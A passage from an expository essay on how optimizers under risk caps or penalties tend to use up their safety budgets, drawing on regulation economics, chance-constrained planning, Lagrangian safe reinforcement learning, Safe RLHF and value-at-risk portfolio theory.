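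Comparisons of this kind need shadow prices for real operators, who seldom publish them. Reinforcement-learning researchers can estimate the shadow price by training agents at several risk limits and comparing returns, but a regulator can't easily test an industry under several limits. Economists have instead estimated it from loopholes. American fuel-economy rules gave carmakers extra credit toward the standard for vehicles that could also burn other fuels. A profit-maximizing carmaker uses such a loophole until another unit of relief costs as much as real compliance would, so economists can infer the marginal cost of compliance from the observable cost of the loophole. *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (Anderson and Sallee, 2011) estimates this way that tightening the standard by one mile per gallon would have cost $9 to $27 per vehicle.

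*The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements* (Manela, 2016) reports a similar estimate by Manela and Roni Kisin for 18 American banking groups before the 2008 crisis. One more percentage point of required capital would have cost them about $220 million a year in total, or 0.4% of an average bank's profits. The low cost could mean that the rule was cheap to follow or that it was easy to avoid. Manela calculates that regulators might have had to raise the requirement by ten points to get one more point of real capital. A low shadow price is therefore good news only if the operator is actually complying.

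### Charging for risk instead of capping it

If a regulator can work out a shadow price, it could charge that price for risk and drop the cap. Weitzman compared the two instruments for anything that a planner wants to control. With full information and convexity they give the same result. When the planner is unsure of the producer's costs, the expected advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is approximately

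Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / 2C″²

For safety, C″ is the rate at which the cost of removing another unit of risk rises, and B″, which is negative or zero, is the rate at which the benefit of removing it changes. σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost. A price does better than a fixed quantity when costs curve more sharply than benefits, and worse when benefits change abruptly, as they do at the pollution level that makes a river unfit for swimming.

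This seems to favour charging for risk. Halving the probability of a given accident halves its expected deaths, so the benefit of safety is nearly linear and B″ is close to zero. But the plant's costs are piecewise linear, and on a straight stretch a tiny change in the charge can have a large effect. At $10.1 million per point the system guards everything, and at $9.9 million it leaves C unguarded. If a point of risk does $10 million of harm, this jump doesn't matter because the two outcomes are almost equally good. But if the regulator has badly underestimated the harm and charges $1 million per point, the system buys no guards and runs at 3%. A cap would prevent that. Weitzman likewise thought planners would often prefer to set quantities because doing so is better at avoiding very bad mistakes.

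A price has a further advantage when many producers have independent costs, because those with cheaper precautions take more of them. Producers whose costs are perfectly correlated behave like a single producer, so a price would not have this advantage with identical copies of one plant.

What the regulator charges for matters as much as the amount. A charge of $6 million per percentage point of accident probability leads the plant to guard A, B and D and leave C unguarded, exactly as the 1% cap does. A charge of $2 million per expected death reverses the choice:

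| Rule | Left unguarded | Spending on guards | Probability of an accident | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% cap | C | $8 million | 1% | 10 |
| $2 million per expected death | A, B and D | $10 million | 2% | 0.065 |
| Both | D | $13 million | 1% | 0.05 |

The charge alone removes nearly all the expected deaths, although it doubles the probability of an accident. Adding the cap costs another $3 million and averts another 0.015 expected deaths, or $200 million per expected death averted. That is hard to justify if the estimated death tolls are right. If D could actually kill five hundred people, the regulator would want a cap to limit the probability of an accident, though this one would still leave D unguarded.

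A charge on risk can also keep risk below a cap. If the first town had to pay $1 million per percentage point of risk as well as meet its 1% limit, it would build until the shadow price reached $1 million, at a risk of about 0.33%. British safety law has a similar effect when it requires further precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove.

Both the cap and the charge depend on the verifier's estimate. Under a charge, the operator saves money on every unit of risk the verifier misses, however safe the system already is, whereas an operator with slack under a cap gains nothing by hiding a little risk.

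## Do planning algorithms use up the budget when they can move risk between steps?

The two towns in the last section could save money by moving permitted risk from one sea wall to the other. A planning algorithm can make the same kind of trade between steps on its own, because it decides every step of a task and often has a single risk limit for the whole task. In simulations, planners that choose how much risk to take at each step mostly end up close to the limit, while planners that spread risk evenly across the steps often stay far below it.

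*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) explains why a planner would move risk between steps, using the example of a racing car that must finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. A good driver keeps a safety margin from the walls. Narrowing that margin at a corner shortens the path, but narrowing it along a straight gains nothing, so the best plan saves its risk for the corner, which is called *risk allocation*.

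### Splitting one limit into many

It is hard to calculate the probability that anything at all goes wrong over a long run. Planners therefore often replace the overall limit ε with a small limit δᵢ on each hazard at each step, and require the small limits to add up to no more than ε:

P(any harm) ≤ P(harm 1) + … + P(harm N) ≤ δ₁ + … + δ_N ≤ ε

The first inequality is the *union bound*, which holds however the hazards are related. If the car's position error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, each small limit δᵢ requires the planned path to keep a margin of at least σΦ⁻¹(1 − δᵢ) from the wall. The same quantile sets the height of the sea wall.

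Suppose the car has ten steps and a 1% budget. An even split allows 0.1% per step, which requires a margin of 3.09σ at every step. If the corner gets 0.91% and the other nine steps get 0.01% each, the margin at the corner shrinks to 2.36σ and the margins elsewhere grow to 3.72σ. The wider margins on the straights barely worsen the plan, and the smaller margin at the corner lets the car cut it.

The union bound wastes some of the budget because it counts a run twice if two harms happen in it. In the worst case, all N harms always happen together and the true risk is ε/N. If no two harms can happen in the same run, nothing is wasted. Ono and colleagues think most practical problems are closer to the second case, since hitting an obstacle at one step doesn't usually mean hitting another later. If the harms are independent, the waste is proportional to the square of the budget, and they put the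 true risk at about 0.99% for a 1% budget. So when a planner leaves a large part of its budget unused, the cause is more likely to be how it split the budget than the union bound.

The plant is an extreme case. An even split of its 1% cap allows 0.25% for each accident. Every unguarded accident has a probability of at least 0.5%, so without mixing, the AI system has to buy all four guards for $18 million, which reduces the risk to zero. If it can choose the split, it gives the whole 1% to accident C and spends $8 million.

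### Moving the unused allowance

Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams published a method for improving the split, *iterative risk allocation*, in 2008. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, use a version with these steps:

1. Split the budget evenly and find the cheapest plan that meets all the small limits.
2. Compare each small limit with the risk that the plan actually takes there, to see which limits bind.
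3. Lower every limit that doesn't bind part of the way towards the risk taken.
4. Share the freed risk equally among the limits that do bind.
5. Find the cheapest plan under the new limits, and repeat until the cost stops falling.

Here is one round with invented numbers, for a car with a 3% risk budget over three stretches of track. When the plan takes less risk on a stretch than its limit allows, that limit moves halfway towards the risk taken.

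| Stretch | First limit | Risk the first plan takes | Second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First straight | 1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Second straight | 1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Corner | 1% | 1% | 1.7% |

The old plan still meets the lowered limits on the straights, and raising the limit at the corner only allows more plans. Each new plan is therefore at least as good by the planner's objective as the one before it, and the total permitted risk stays at 3%.

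The method moves only risk that the current plan leaves unused, so it can stop too early. If a single planner built both towns' sea walls under a joint 2% limit, an even split would put each wall exactly at its 1% limit. The algorithm would then stop because there is no unused risk to move, although moving risk between the walls would still save money. The two towns seem to be a counterexample to Pilipovsky and Tsiotras's claim that the split is optimal once every limit binds. The algorithm would also stop at once in the plant, because none of the four limits binds under the even split and so none is eligible to receive the unused risk.

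Ono and colleagues avoid the first of these problems by choosing the path and the division of the risk budget together. With normally distributed errors, a fixed rule for correcting them and no obstacles, this is a convex problem that standard solvers handle well. At the solution, the marginal benefit of risk is the same at every step that has a share of the budget. Obstacles make the problem harder because the algorithm must also search over which side of each one to pass.

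### How much risk the optimized plans take

Covariance steering controls both the average path of a system and the spread of its possible positions around that path. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras applied it to a simulated 300 kg spacecraft docking with another in orbit, over 15 steps of four seconds each. The spacecraft could have at most a 3% chance of leaving its line-of-sight corridor at any point in the approach. It flew close to two sides of the corridor for most of the approach, so an even split left the shares of the budget for the other sides largely unused, and the plan had a risk of 1.23%. Optimizing the split raised the risk to 2.998%. Two other controllers that split their budgets evenly had risks of 1.13% and 0.105%.

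Pilipovsky and Tsiotras report that the extra risk only slightly improved the spacecraft's objective, which combined distance from the target with thrust. The optimized plan also let the final position and velocity vary more, though within the separate limit on their spread.

The reported 2.998% may be a sum of the risks at each step, which would slightly overstate the chance of any violation. If violations were independent and spread evenly over many steps, that chance would be about 2.96%. It is probably lower still, because a spacecraft outside its corridor at one step is likely to be outside it at the next. Even so, the optimized plan clearly used far more of the budget than the even split did.

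Ono and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured failures by simulation. Each algorithm planned 100 ten-step routes across a square, with an obstacle in a different random place each time and a 1% limit on the probability of failure. They estimated each plan's failure probability from a million simulated runs. In the table below, "cost" means expected control effort.

| Planner | Average probability of failure | Average cost |
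|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.022% | 0.726 |
| Optimized split, no correction of errors on the way | 0.95% | 0.672 |
| Optimized split, with correction | 0.96% | 0.666 |
| Planning against 100 random samples | 12.4% | 0.635 |

Splitting the risk budget evenly between steps left about 98% of it unused. The best optimized planner had 44 times the failure probability of the even split and reduced the objective by 8%. The sampling planner reduced the objective further, but only because its failure probability was twelve times the limit.

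The two middle rows differ in how well the vehicle controls itself. Correcting errors on the way makes its future position less uncertain, so the same path would be safer. But in all 100 cases the planner chose a path that scored better on its objective, and the average failure probability hardly changed. Under a limit like this one, better control won't necessarily make a system safer, because the planner can use the improvement to raise that score instead of reducing risk.

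Researchers in this field generally treat unused risk as a defect. Ono and colleagues measure how far a plan is from optimal by dividing the risk limit by the plan's actual failure probability. By that measure, the even split is the worst of the planners that stay within the limit, although it is also by far the safest. It was 44 times safer because it used a crude approximation, not by design, and switching to a better algorithm removes the extra safety.

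### Mixing routes in a warehouse

A planner can also move risk between runs. Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026), in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, simulated a robot that crosses a warehouse either directly, through a zone where people pick goods, or by a detour. Contact in the picking zone ends the run. The robot's planner penalizes each route for its contact risk and adjusts the penalty after every run. The penalty rises in proportion to 1 − ε after a contact and falls in proportion to ε after a run without one. These changes cancel out only if contacts happen in a fraction ε of runs. If the robot has been safer than the limit requires, the penalty falls until it is low enough for the planner to take the direct route again or it reaches zero.

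Without a limit, the robot made contact in 30.7% of runs. The contact rates below are averages over versions of the warehouse with different terrain.

| Limit | Average contact rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26.8% | 22.41 |
| 2% | 1.1% | 33.99 |

The contact rate falls with a lower limit, but it tracks the limit less closely than in the path-planning study. The robot left about a tenth of the looser budget unused and nearly half of the tighter one.

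No single route has a contact rate near 15%, so at limits of 20% and 10% the planner switches between two routes from run to run, as the theory of constrained decision processes predicts. Switching has a lower cost than the best single route that meets the limit (25.49 against 29.35), but it meets the limit only on average over time. Arief and colleagues warn that at these intermediate limits the charge keeps overshooting and undershooting, so some of the simulated warehouses can exceed the limit even though the average complies. People working in such a warehouse would have less protection than the average suggests.

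### A fresh allowance at every replan

Many controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first step, observe the result and plan again, which is called *receding-horizon control*. If each new plan gets a new risk allowance, the total risk over the whole run can exceed the limit set for it.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, show the problem on a racetrack with two sharp curves. The car has a 10% chance of crashing if it takes the first curve at 100 mph or the second at 90 mph, and no chance of crashing on either at 70 mph. Its overall limit is a 10% chance of a crash. The first plan is to take the first curve at 100 and the second at 70, which uses the whole allowance on the first curve. If the car survives, it plans again with another 10% and takes the second curve at 90. The total probability of a crash is

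0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Both plans met the 10% limit when the car made them. The second plan left out the risk at the first curve because the car had already passed it safely, but the limit was supposed to cover both curves. Replanning therefore gave the car a second 10% allowance, and the total risk grows with the number of allowances, as it does with a limit per action.

Giving each plan only its proportional share of the budget ε does not prevent this. If the task has T steps and each plan looks N steps ahead, that share is εN/T. The planner can use the whole share on the step it is about to take and then get another share at the next step. Over T steps the permitted risk can therefore add up to εN, which is N times the limit.

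Huang and colleagues propose carrying forward the risk already used. The controller starts with a fixed budget and subtracts the risk of each action it takes, including the risk of the emergency stop it might need next. If no plan fits within what remains, the vehicle stops. (A designer can also add a small amount to the budget at every step, so that the limit grows with time.) On the racetrack, the car has no budget left after taking the first curve at 100, so it must take the second at 70, and the total risk stays at 10%. Huang and colleagues prove that the method keeps the collision probability within the budget if the model's probabilities are right and at least one plan fits the budget at the start.

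Each planner ran 1,000 trials in a simulated trailer yard, where a vehicle had to get past another one turning left. The budget was a 1% chance of collision.

| Planner | Collision rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once, never replans | 0.7% | 24.678 |
| Replans with a fresh allowance | 0.1% | 24.177 |
| Replans with a fresh allowance and optimistic forecasts | 1.5% | 23.866 |
| Replans with a running budget | 1.0% | 24.021 |

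Huang and colleagues take the exact match between 1.0% and the budget as a sign that their planner takes all the risk it is allowed in order to reduce cost. That is probably right, though they give an error of ±0.3 points on the rate because they ran only a thousand trials. In a second experiment the budget was one in a million, so a thousand trials produced no collisions and couldn't show how much of the budget each planner used. They also ran the method on a real truck among simulated obstacles. When the simulated oncoming truck turned, the controller used most of its budget at the turning point, much as the racing car takes its risk at the corner.

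The planner with a fresh allowance, which can far exceed the limit on the racetrack, had the fewest collisions in the trailer yard. That scenario had only one risky moment, so the planner had little chance to use its allowance twice. It also planned as if it would receive no further observations, so it overestimated future uncertainty. Compared with this planner, the running budget cut the cost by 0.6% but raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 1.0%. An operator who switched to the running budget would still comply with the 1% limit, so a regulator who wanted to keep the lower rate would have to set the limit at 0.1%.

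## Do reinforcement-learning agents settle at their cost limit?

The planners in the last section had a model of how risky each plan was. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has to learn this by trial and error. It acts, collects rewards and costs, and shifts its policy towards whatever worked better. To keep the agent's expected total cost below a limit, designers usually add a penalty for cost and adjust it during training. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested the standard version of this method on eight simulated tasks and found that average costs were between 78% and 111% of the limit.

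An agent might settle at its cost limit because the best permitted policy is there. But the training method also pushes the cost towards the limit for a separate reason, and some agents, when given a much higher limit, use all of it without earning more reward.

### How the penalty adjusts itself

Lagrangian training gives the agent the combined objective

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost, d the cost limit and λ the multiplier, or price of cost. Training repeats these steps:

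1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its average reward and cost.
2. Change the policy slightly to improve J_R − λJ_C.
3. Update the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, so a positive multiplier stops changing only when the cost equals the limit. The multiplier can also stay at zero if the cost is at or below the limit. In that case the agent complies even though it ignores cost, so the limit doesn't affect its behavior.

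This agrees with complementary slackness, but step 3 doesn't use the reward. The multiplier falls whenever the cost is below the limit, whether or not a higher cost would increase the agent's reward.

Even if training never comes to rest, its average cost approaches the limit. Adding up K updates during which the multiplier stays above zero gives

average cost − d = (λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK)

If the multiplier stays within some fixed range, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as K grows.

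In the chemical plant example, this average may be a poor guide to the policy at any one moment. Suppose the AI system learns its policy under the 0.7% cap, with η = 1, and can't mix policies. At each update it picks the best set of guards for the current price of risk, measured in millions of dollars per percentage point. It leaves C unguarded when the price is between $5 million and $10 million, and guards everything when the price is higher.

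| Update | Price | Left unguarded | Risk | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.95 | C | 1% | +0.3 |
| 2 | 10.25 | Nothing | 0% | −0.7 |
| 3 | 9.55 | C | 1% | +0.3 |
| 4 | 9.85 | C | 1% | +0.3 |
| 5 | 10.15 | Nothing | 0% | −0.7 |

The penalty returns to 9.95 after ten updates, and C is unguarded in seven of them, so the average risk is exactly 0.7%, although no single policy has that risk. If the operator stops training at a random update and deploys the current policy, the plant has a 70% chance of running at 1% risk, which exceeds the cap.

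### Oscillation and its correction

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei assigned a cost of 1 to every time step with an unsafe interaction and set a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The robot could therefore have unsafe interactions in 2.5% of time steps on average.

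They compared Lagrangian versions of two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with constrained policy optimization, which calculates its penalty from scratch at each update. The scores below are averages over 18 tasks, relative to an agent trained by PPO with no cost limit.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 24% | 2.6% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 33% | 1.8% |
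| Constrained policy optimization | 78% | 59% |

The Lagrangian agents came close to complying, but the last column counts only cost above the limit, so it doesn't show how far below it they stayed. An agent could also come close to complying without learning the task. With a four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier nearly met the limit but earned essentially no reward.

The costs of Lagrangian agents also tend to swing above and below the limit during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explained this with control theory in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The multiplier adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. It rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it is at its peak when the cost comes back down to the limit, and it keeps pushing the cost down. The multiplier then falls while the cost is below the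 limit and is at its lowest when the cost comes back up to the limit, so the cost overshoots again.

Their correction adds two faster terms, which makes the multiplier a PID controller (proportional, integral and derivative):

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the current excess of the cost over the limit, I is the accumulated excess, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The K's are constants that the designer chooses. The first term responds immediately to a violation, and the last counteracts a rising cost before it reaches the limit.

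For a policy with a single parameter x and a cost excess g(x), and leaving out the derivative term, the learning process approximately follows the equation of a damped spring:

ẍ + (A + βg′²)ẋ + αgg′ = 0

A is the curvature of the combined objective, and α and β are the strengths of the integral and proportional terms. Since βg′² is never negative, the proportional term can only add damping. The system still comes to rest where ẋ = 0 and g = 0 for any β, so the correction makes training steadier but leaves the equilibrium cost at the limit.

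Stooke and colleagues damped the swings this way at limits from 50 to 200 in a button-pressing task with the four-legged robot. A much faster integral term also removed the swings, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which compares algorithms in a software library for safe reinforcement learning, also reports large swings with the ordinary multiplier and much smaller extremes with PID.

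Stooke and colleagues describe the cost limit as a setpoint, like the temperature set on a thermostat. This describes the multiplier's behavior well, but a thermostat corrects temperatures both above and below its setpoint, while a safety limit is supposed to restrict only costs above the limit.

### Where the costs end up

The 2026 version of the study by Spoor and colleagues covers 2,480 training runs on Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four navigation tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a simple robot moves around a plane and must avoid certain areas or objects. In four velocity tasks, simulated walking robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant) move forward as fast as they can, subject to a speed limit.

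They first trained agents with 25 different fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to find the best reward available at each cost level. They then compared three ways of meeting a given limit: the ordinary update, a PID update, and a fixed multiplier chosen from the earlier results. Each combination had ten runs of 35 million steps, differing only in random seed. The table lists mean costs over the last 5% of training, with the tasks in the order above.

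| Tasks and limit | Ordinary update | PID update | Fixed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 10 | 9.61, 9.06, 7.78, 8.88 | 4.10, 27.47, 15.56, 10.68 | 3.91, 8.49, 11.39, 11.88 |
| Navigation, 25 | 19.94, 25.52, 26.73, 25.35 | 23.37, 30.84, 24.85, 20.36 | 4.75, 25.48, 14.11, 28.05 |
| Velocity, 25 | 24.54, 22.64, 22.26, 27.75 | 26.56, 29.82, 16.76, 18.60 | 6.31, 2.96, 4.82, 0.52 |
| Velocity, 400 | 358, 382, 315, 323 | 347, 418, 387, 377 | 429, 410, 284, 506 |

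With the ordinary update, the mean cost averaged 92% of the limit across the sixteen cases. It exceeded the limit in four, by at most 11%. When the limit for the walking robots rose from 25 to 400, their costs rose roughly in proportion.

Agents trained with fixed multipliers ended both below and above the cost limit. On the velocity tasks they used between 2% and 25% of the limit of 25, and with a limit of 400 their costs ended between 284 and 506. Training with the right fixed multiplier should in theory solve the constrained problem, but neighbouring multipliers in the sweep differed by about 21%, and on tasks where costs can reach the hundreds, a small error in the multiplier can change the cost a lot. Unlike a fixed multiplier, the ordinary update has feedback to correct such errors, which is why its costs end up much closer to the limit.

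The PID results look worse than the theory suggests. On the Goal task with a limit of 10, the mean cost was 27.47. This can't be an equilibrium, because the accumulated excess was still growing. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with no derivative term and an integral constant of 0.0001. At that setting, an excess of 17 adds only about 0.002 to the multiplier at each update, while the fixed multiplier they chose for that case was 4.67. The controller had probably not finished adjusting, and a faster setting might have ended closer to the limit.

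### When the average complies and the run doesn't

Many runs can exceed the limit even when the average cost is close to it. On the Circle task, with a limit of 10, the ordinary update had a mean cost of 9.61 and a standard deviation of 2.43 between seeds. If costs are roughly normally distributed, about 44% of runs exceed the limit. On the Goal task, with a limit of 25, the mean was 2% above the limit, but costs varied so little between runs that about four in five would exceed it under the same assumption.

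Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should therefore train to a stricter limit than the one they need to meet. For 95% of runs on the Circle task to stay below a cost of 10, the mean would have to fall to about 6 if the spread stayed the same, so a designer might train with a limit of 6.

The reward lost to this margin depends on the shadow price, which is the slope of the frontier. For Hopper, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again, so the same margin loses less reward on the flatter stretch. On the Button task the slope hardly changes, so each unit of margin loses about the same reward at any limit.

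### Cost that earns nothing

If optimality alone kept agents near the limit, a looser limit should let them earn more. The velocity tasks let us check this, because the two limits differ by a factor of sixteen. These are the results for the ordinary update:

| Robot | Mean cost at limit 25 | Mean cost at limit 400 | Reward at limit 25 | Reward at limit 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 24.5 | 358 | 1,683 | 1,683 |
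| Walker2d | 22.6 | 382 | 3,128 | 3,400 |
| HalfCheetah | 22.3 | 315 | 2,746 | 2,940 |
| Ant | 27.8 | 323 | 3,387 | 2,727 |

Hopper's cost rose almost fifteenfold while its reward hardly changed, and Ant's reward fell. Some of these reward differences are small compared with the spread between seeds, but the agents' costs clearly rose, with little gain in reward.

More reward was available with fixed multipliers chosen for the cost limit of 400, which gave the same four robots average rewards of 1,980, 4,334, 4,089 and 4,023. Three of the robots exceeded that limit, so their rewards aren't fair comparisons, but HalfCheetah's average cost was only 284. The ordinary update found policies that used most of the allowed cost but missed much of the available reward.

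The likely cause is the multiplier's fall. While the cost is well below 400, the multiplier keeps dropping until training barely discourages speeding. The policy can then drift into behaviour that raises the cost but earns almost no extra reward. An exact optimizer would also end up near the limit in most of these tasks, but it would gain reward in return for the cost it incurred.

A designer could reduce this drift by setting a small positive minimum for the multiplier, much as a charge on top of the limit kept the sea wall's risk below 1%. Choosing this minimum badly would matter less than choosing a fixed penalty badly, because the limit would still apply.

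Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the cost limit marks this point. This makes sense for a robot arm that can bear a certain load, but much less for the probability of a fatal accident, where any reduction saves lives on average. Their rule for comparing agents doesn't fully follow the argument, since it gives agents that meet the limit credit for lower costs during training.

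### Newer rules for the multiplier

Several methods from 2026 change how the multiplier responds, and some of them change where the agent comes to rest.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates the disturbances acting on a system and cancels them. The controller compares the agent's cost with a target that starts at the agent's present cost and moves smoothly to the limit. In a task where a simulated car pushes a box, agents trained by TRPO violated the limit during 55% of training with the ordinary multiplier, 45% with PID and 29% with ADRC.

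The target still ends at the limit, but the choice of controller affects the final cost. On a swimming task, agents trained with PPO finished with a mean cost of 16.8 under ADRC and 22.4 under PID, though ADRC earned slightly less reward. With TRPO, ADRC had both the lower cost (19.0 against 21.3) and the higher reward. Tuning matters even more during training, when reducing one of the controller's constants from 1 to 0.01 on a driving task lowered the average cost from 39.9 to 15.4. The cost an agent incurs therefore depends partly on settings unrelated to the limit.

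Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a more extreme version of the oscillation. Hold the policy fixed at an average cost of c, and suppose the multiplier can't exceed λ_max. The multiplier that exactly minimizes the combined objective is then

- 0 if c < d
- any value from 0 to λ_max if c = d
- λ_max if c > d

This is a *bang-bang* response, which switches between no penalty and the full penalty. Ordinary training takes small steps instead of jumping, but on each side of the limit it moves in the same direction as the bang-bang response.

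Their replacement varies smoothly and can start to penalize cost before the limit is reached. It calculates a second average cost, m, which gives more weight to the runs that earned the most reward, and applies a penalty once c + m is above d. If the limit is 25, the ordinary average is 10 and the weighted average is 16, the penalty is already positive. When the multiplier is strictly between zero and its maximum, the agent comes to rest where

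c + m = d + λ/β

and β is a constant that the designer chooses. The agent settles exactly at the limit only if β makes λ/β equal to m. With a large β it can settle well below the limit, at about half of it if c and m are similar. With a small β it can settle above.

So a designer can choose a training rule that keeps cost below the limit. Yu and colleagues treat any lost reward as a gap to be bounded, and don't present staying below the limit as the aim. They prove that training reaches the constrained optimum if β is matched to that optimum, but the matching value depends on the optimal multiplier, which nobody knows in advance. They also report that agents trained this way met the mean-cost limit and earned more reward than a human baseline in 6 of 18 settings of HASARD, a benchmark of first-person tasks.

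A third approach sets the cost limit to zero. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) require the agent never to enter an unsafe state, whatever state it starts in, and train a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. A state's cost is the discounted number of future violations. Wherever the multiplier is positive, the agent is again exactly at its limit, which here means that it causes no violations.

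With one overall limit, the multiplier falls whenever cost is below the limit, which encourages the agent to incur more cost. A state's multiplier never falls under exact updates, because a count of violations can't be negative. But the network can spread penalties from dangerous states to safe ones nearby, or lose the penalty for a state that is still dangerous. The method also needs a task in which perfect safety is possible, and its convergence proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, which is hard to guarantee in practice.

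If no policy can meet a limit, whether it is zero or 25, the ordinary multiplier keeps rising until it reaches the maximum the designer has set. The agent's cost ends up near the lowest it can find, but still above the limit. A mean cost just above the limit could be a temporary fluctuation, but a multiplier stuck at its maximum suggests that the agent cannot meet the limit.

### Language models

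Dai, Pan and colleagues used the same kind of multiplier to train a language model in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They trained one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is, then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit.

The update rule is the same whether the policy moves a robot or writes text. If more helpful answers tend to have higher harm scores, the chatbot's average score should drift towards the limit too. There is much less evidence for this than for simulated robots, and a short training run may stop long before the multiplier settles.

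Even an average exactly at the limit would be hard to interpret. *Safe RLHF* scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below, so a chatbot with an average of zero might give only borderline answers, or a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones. A developer who wants to control how often the chatbot gives harmful answers would have to limit that frequency rather than the average score.

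## Which harms does the optimizer leave unguarded?

As the plant's frontier showed, an optimizer under a cap on probability first drops the guards that cost the most per percentage point of risk they remove. The number of people an accident would kill doesn't affect that order. In the plant, the optimizer first drops the guard against accident C, which kills a thousand people.

The plant's numbers are invented, but real ones are likely to look similar for two reasons. Bigger accidents often need bigger precautions, such as thicker containment or a higher sea wall. Severe accidents are also usually rarer than mild ones, which raises the cost of prevention per percentage point of risk even when the guards cost the same. If two guards cost $5 million each, and one prevents an accident that has a 1% chance of happening while the other prevents one that has a 0.1% chance, skipping the first saves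 $5 million per percentage point of added risk and skipping the second saves $50 million. The optimizer therefore skips the guard against the rarer accident first.

The pattern fails when a severe accident is cheap to prevent. If C's guard cost $3 million instead of $10 million, the plant would buy it and leave D unguarded. The pattern also fails when one guard is the only protection against several accidents, because skipping it would use too much of the permitted risk. If C's guard were also the only protection against D, skipping it would leave a 2% risk, above the 1% cap.

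Liability can reverse the choice too. If the operator had to pay $10 million for each death, leaving C unguarded would add $100 million in expected liability, ten times the price of the guard. But a firm worth $500 million can't pay more than it has, so its expected loss from C is at most $5 million, half the price of the guard, and it would still leave C unguarded.

### An investor who insures against everything but the worst

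An optimizer can leave the most severe harms unguarded even when it suffers from them itself. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) showed this for an investor under a probability cap. The cap is on *value-at-risk* (VaR), the loss that an investor exceeds with only a stated probability, so it is a financial form of chance constraint.

The investor starts with wealth W₀ and chooses how much wealth W to have at the end of the period in every possible state of the market:

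maximize E[u(W)]  subject to  E[ξW] ≤ W₀  and  P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

The utility function u rises with wealth but flattens out, so large losses reduce utility disproportionately. Wealth may end below the floor F with a probability of at most α. The first constraint is the budget, where ξ is the *state price*, which is today's price of a dollar delivered in a given state, divided by the state's probability. State prices are highest when the market has done worst, because money is scarcest then.

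If the cap binds, the solution has three regions:

| State of the market | State price | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Good | ξ < ξ₁ | I(yξ) |
| Intermediate | ξ₁ ≤ ξ < ξ₂ | F |
| Worst | ξ ≥ ξ₂ | I(yξ) |

Here I is the inverse of marginal utility u′, and y is the multiplier on the budget constraint. The lower threshold is ξ₁ = u′(F)/y. The upper threshold ξ₂ is the level that the state price exceeds with probability exactly α. The investor therefore insures fully in the intermediate states and not at all in the worst ones.

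To see why, take a state in which the investor would otherwise end below the floor. Raising wealth to F in that state has a net cost, in units of utility, of

G(ξ) = [u(I(yξ)) − yξI(yξ)] − [u(F) − yξF]

and its derivative is

G′(ξ) = y(F − I(yξ))

This is positive whenever I(yξ) is below the floor, so insurance costs more in states with higher prices. Each state counts towards α only by its probability. The cheapest way to comply is therefore to leave the states with the highest prices uninsured until their total probability reaches α, just as the plant skips the guard that costs most per percentage point.

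Every investor of this kind ranks the states in the same order, whatever their wealth or attitude to risk. Both affect how much wealth the investor has in each state, but the set of uninsured states depends only on α and the distribution of state prices. The proof assumes that the investor can buy wealth in any state separately and that the utility of a dollar doesn't depend on the state.

### How much worse the worst losses become

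One of Basak and Shapiro's numerical cases has a one-year horizon, a 5% interest rate, a floor of 90% of starting wealth and α = 1%. The upper threshold ξ₂ is then 2.23. For an investor with logarithmic utility who starts with $100, the formulas give these final amounts:

| State price | No cap | 1% cap | Floor in every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (good) | $200 | $179 | $174 |
| 1.5 (intermediate) | $67 | $90 | $90 |
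| 2.5 (worst 1%) | $40 | $36 | $90 |

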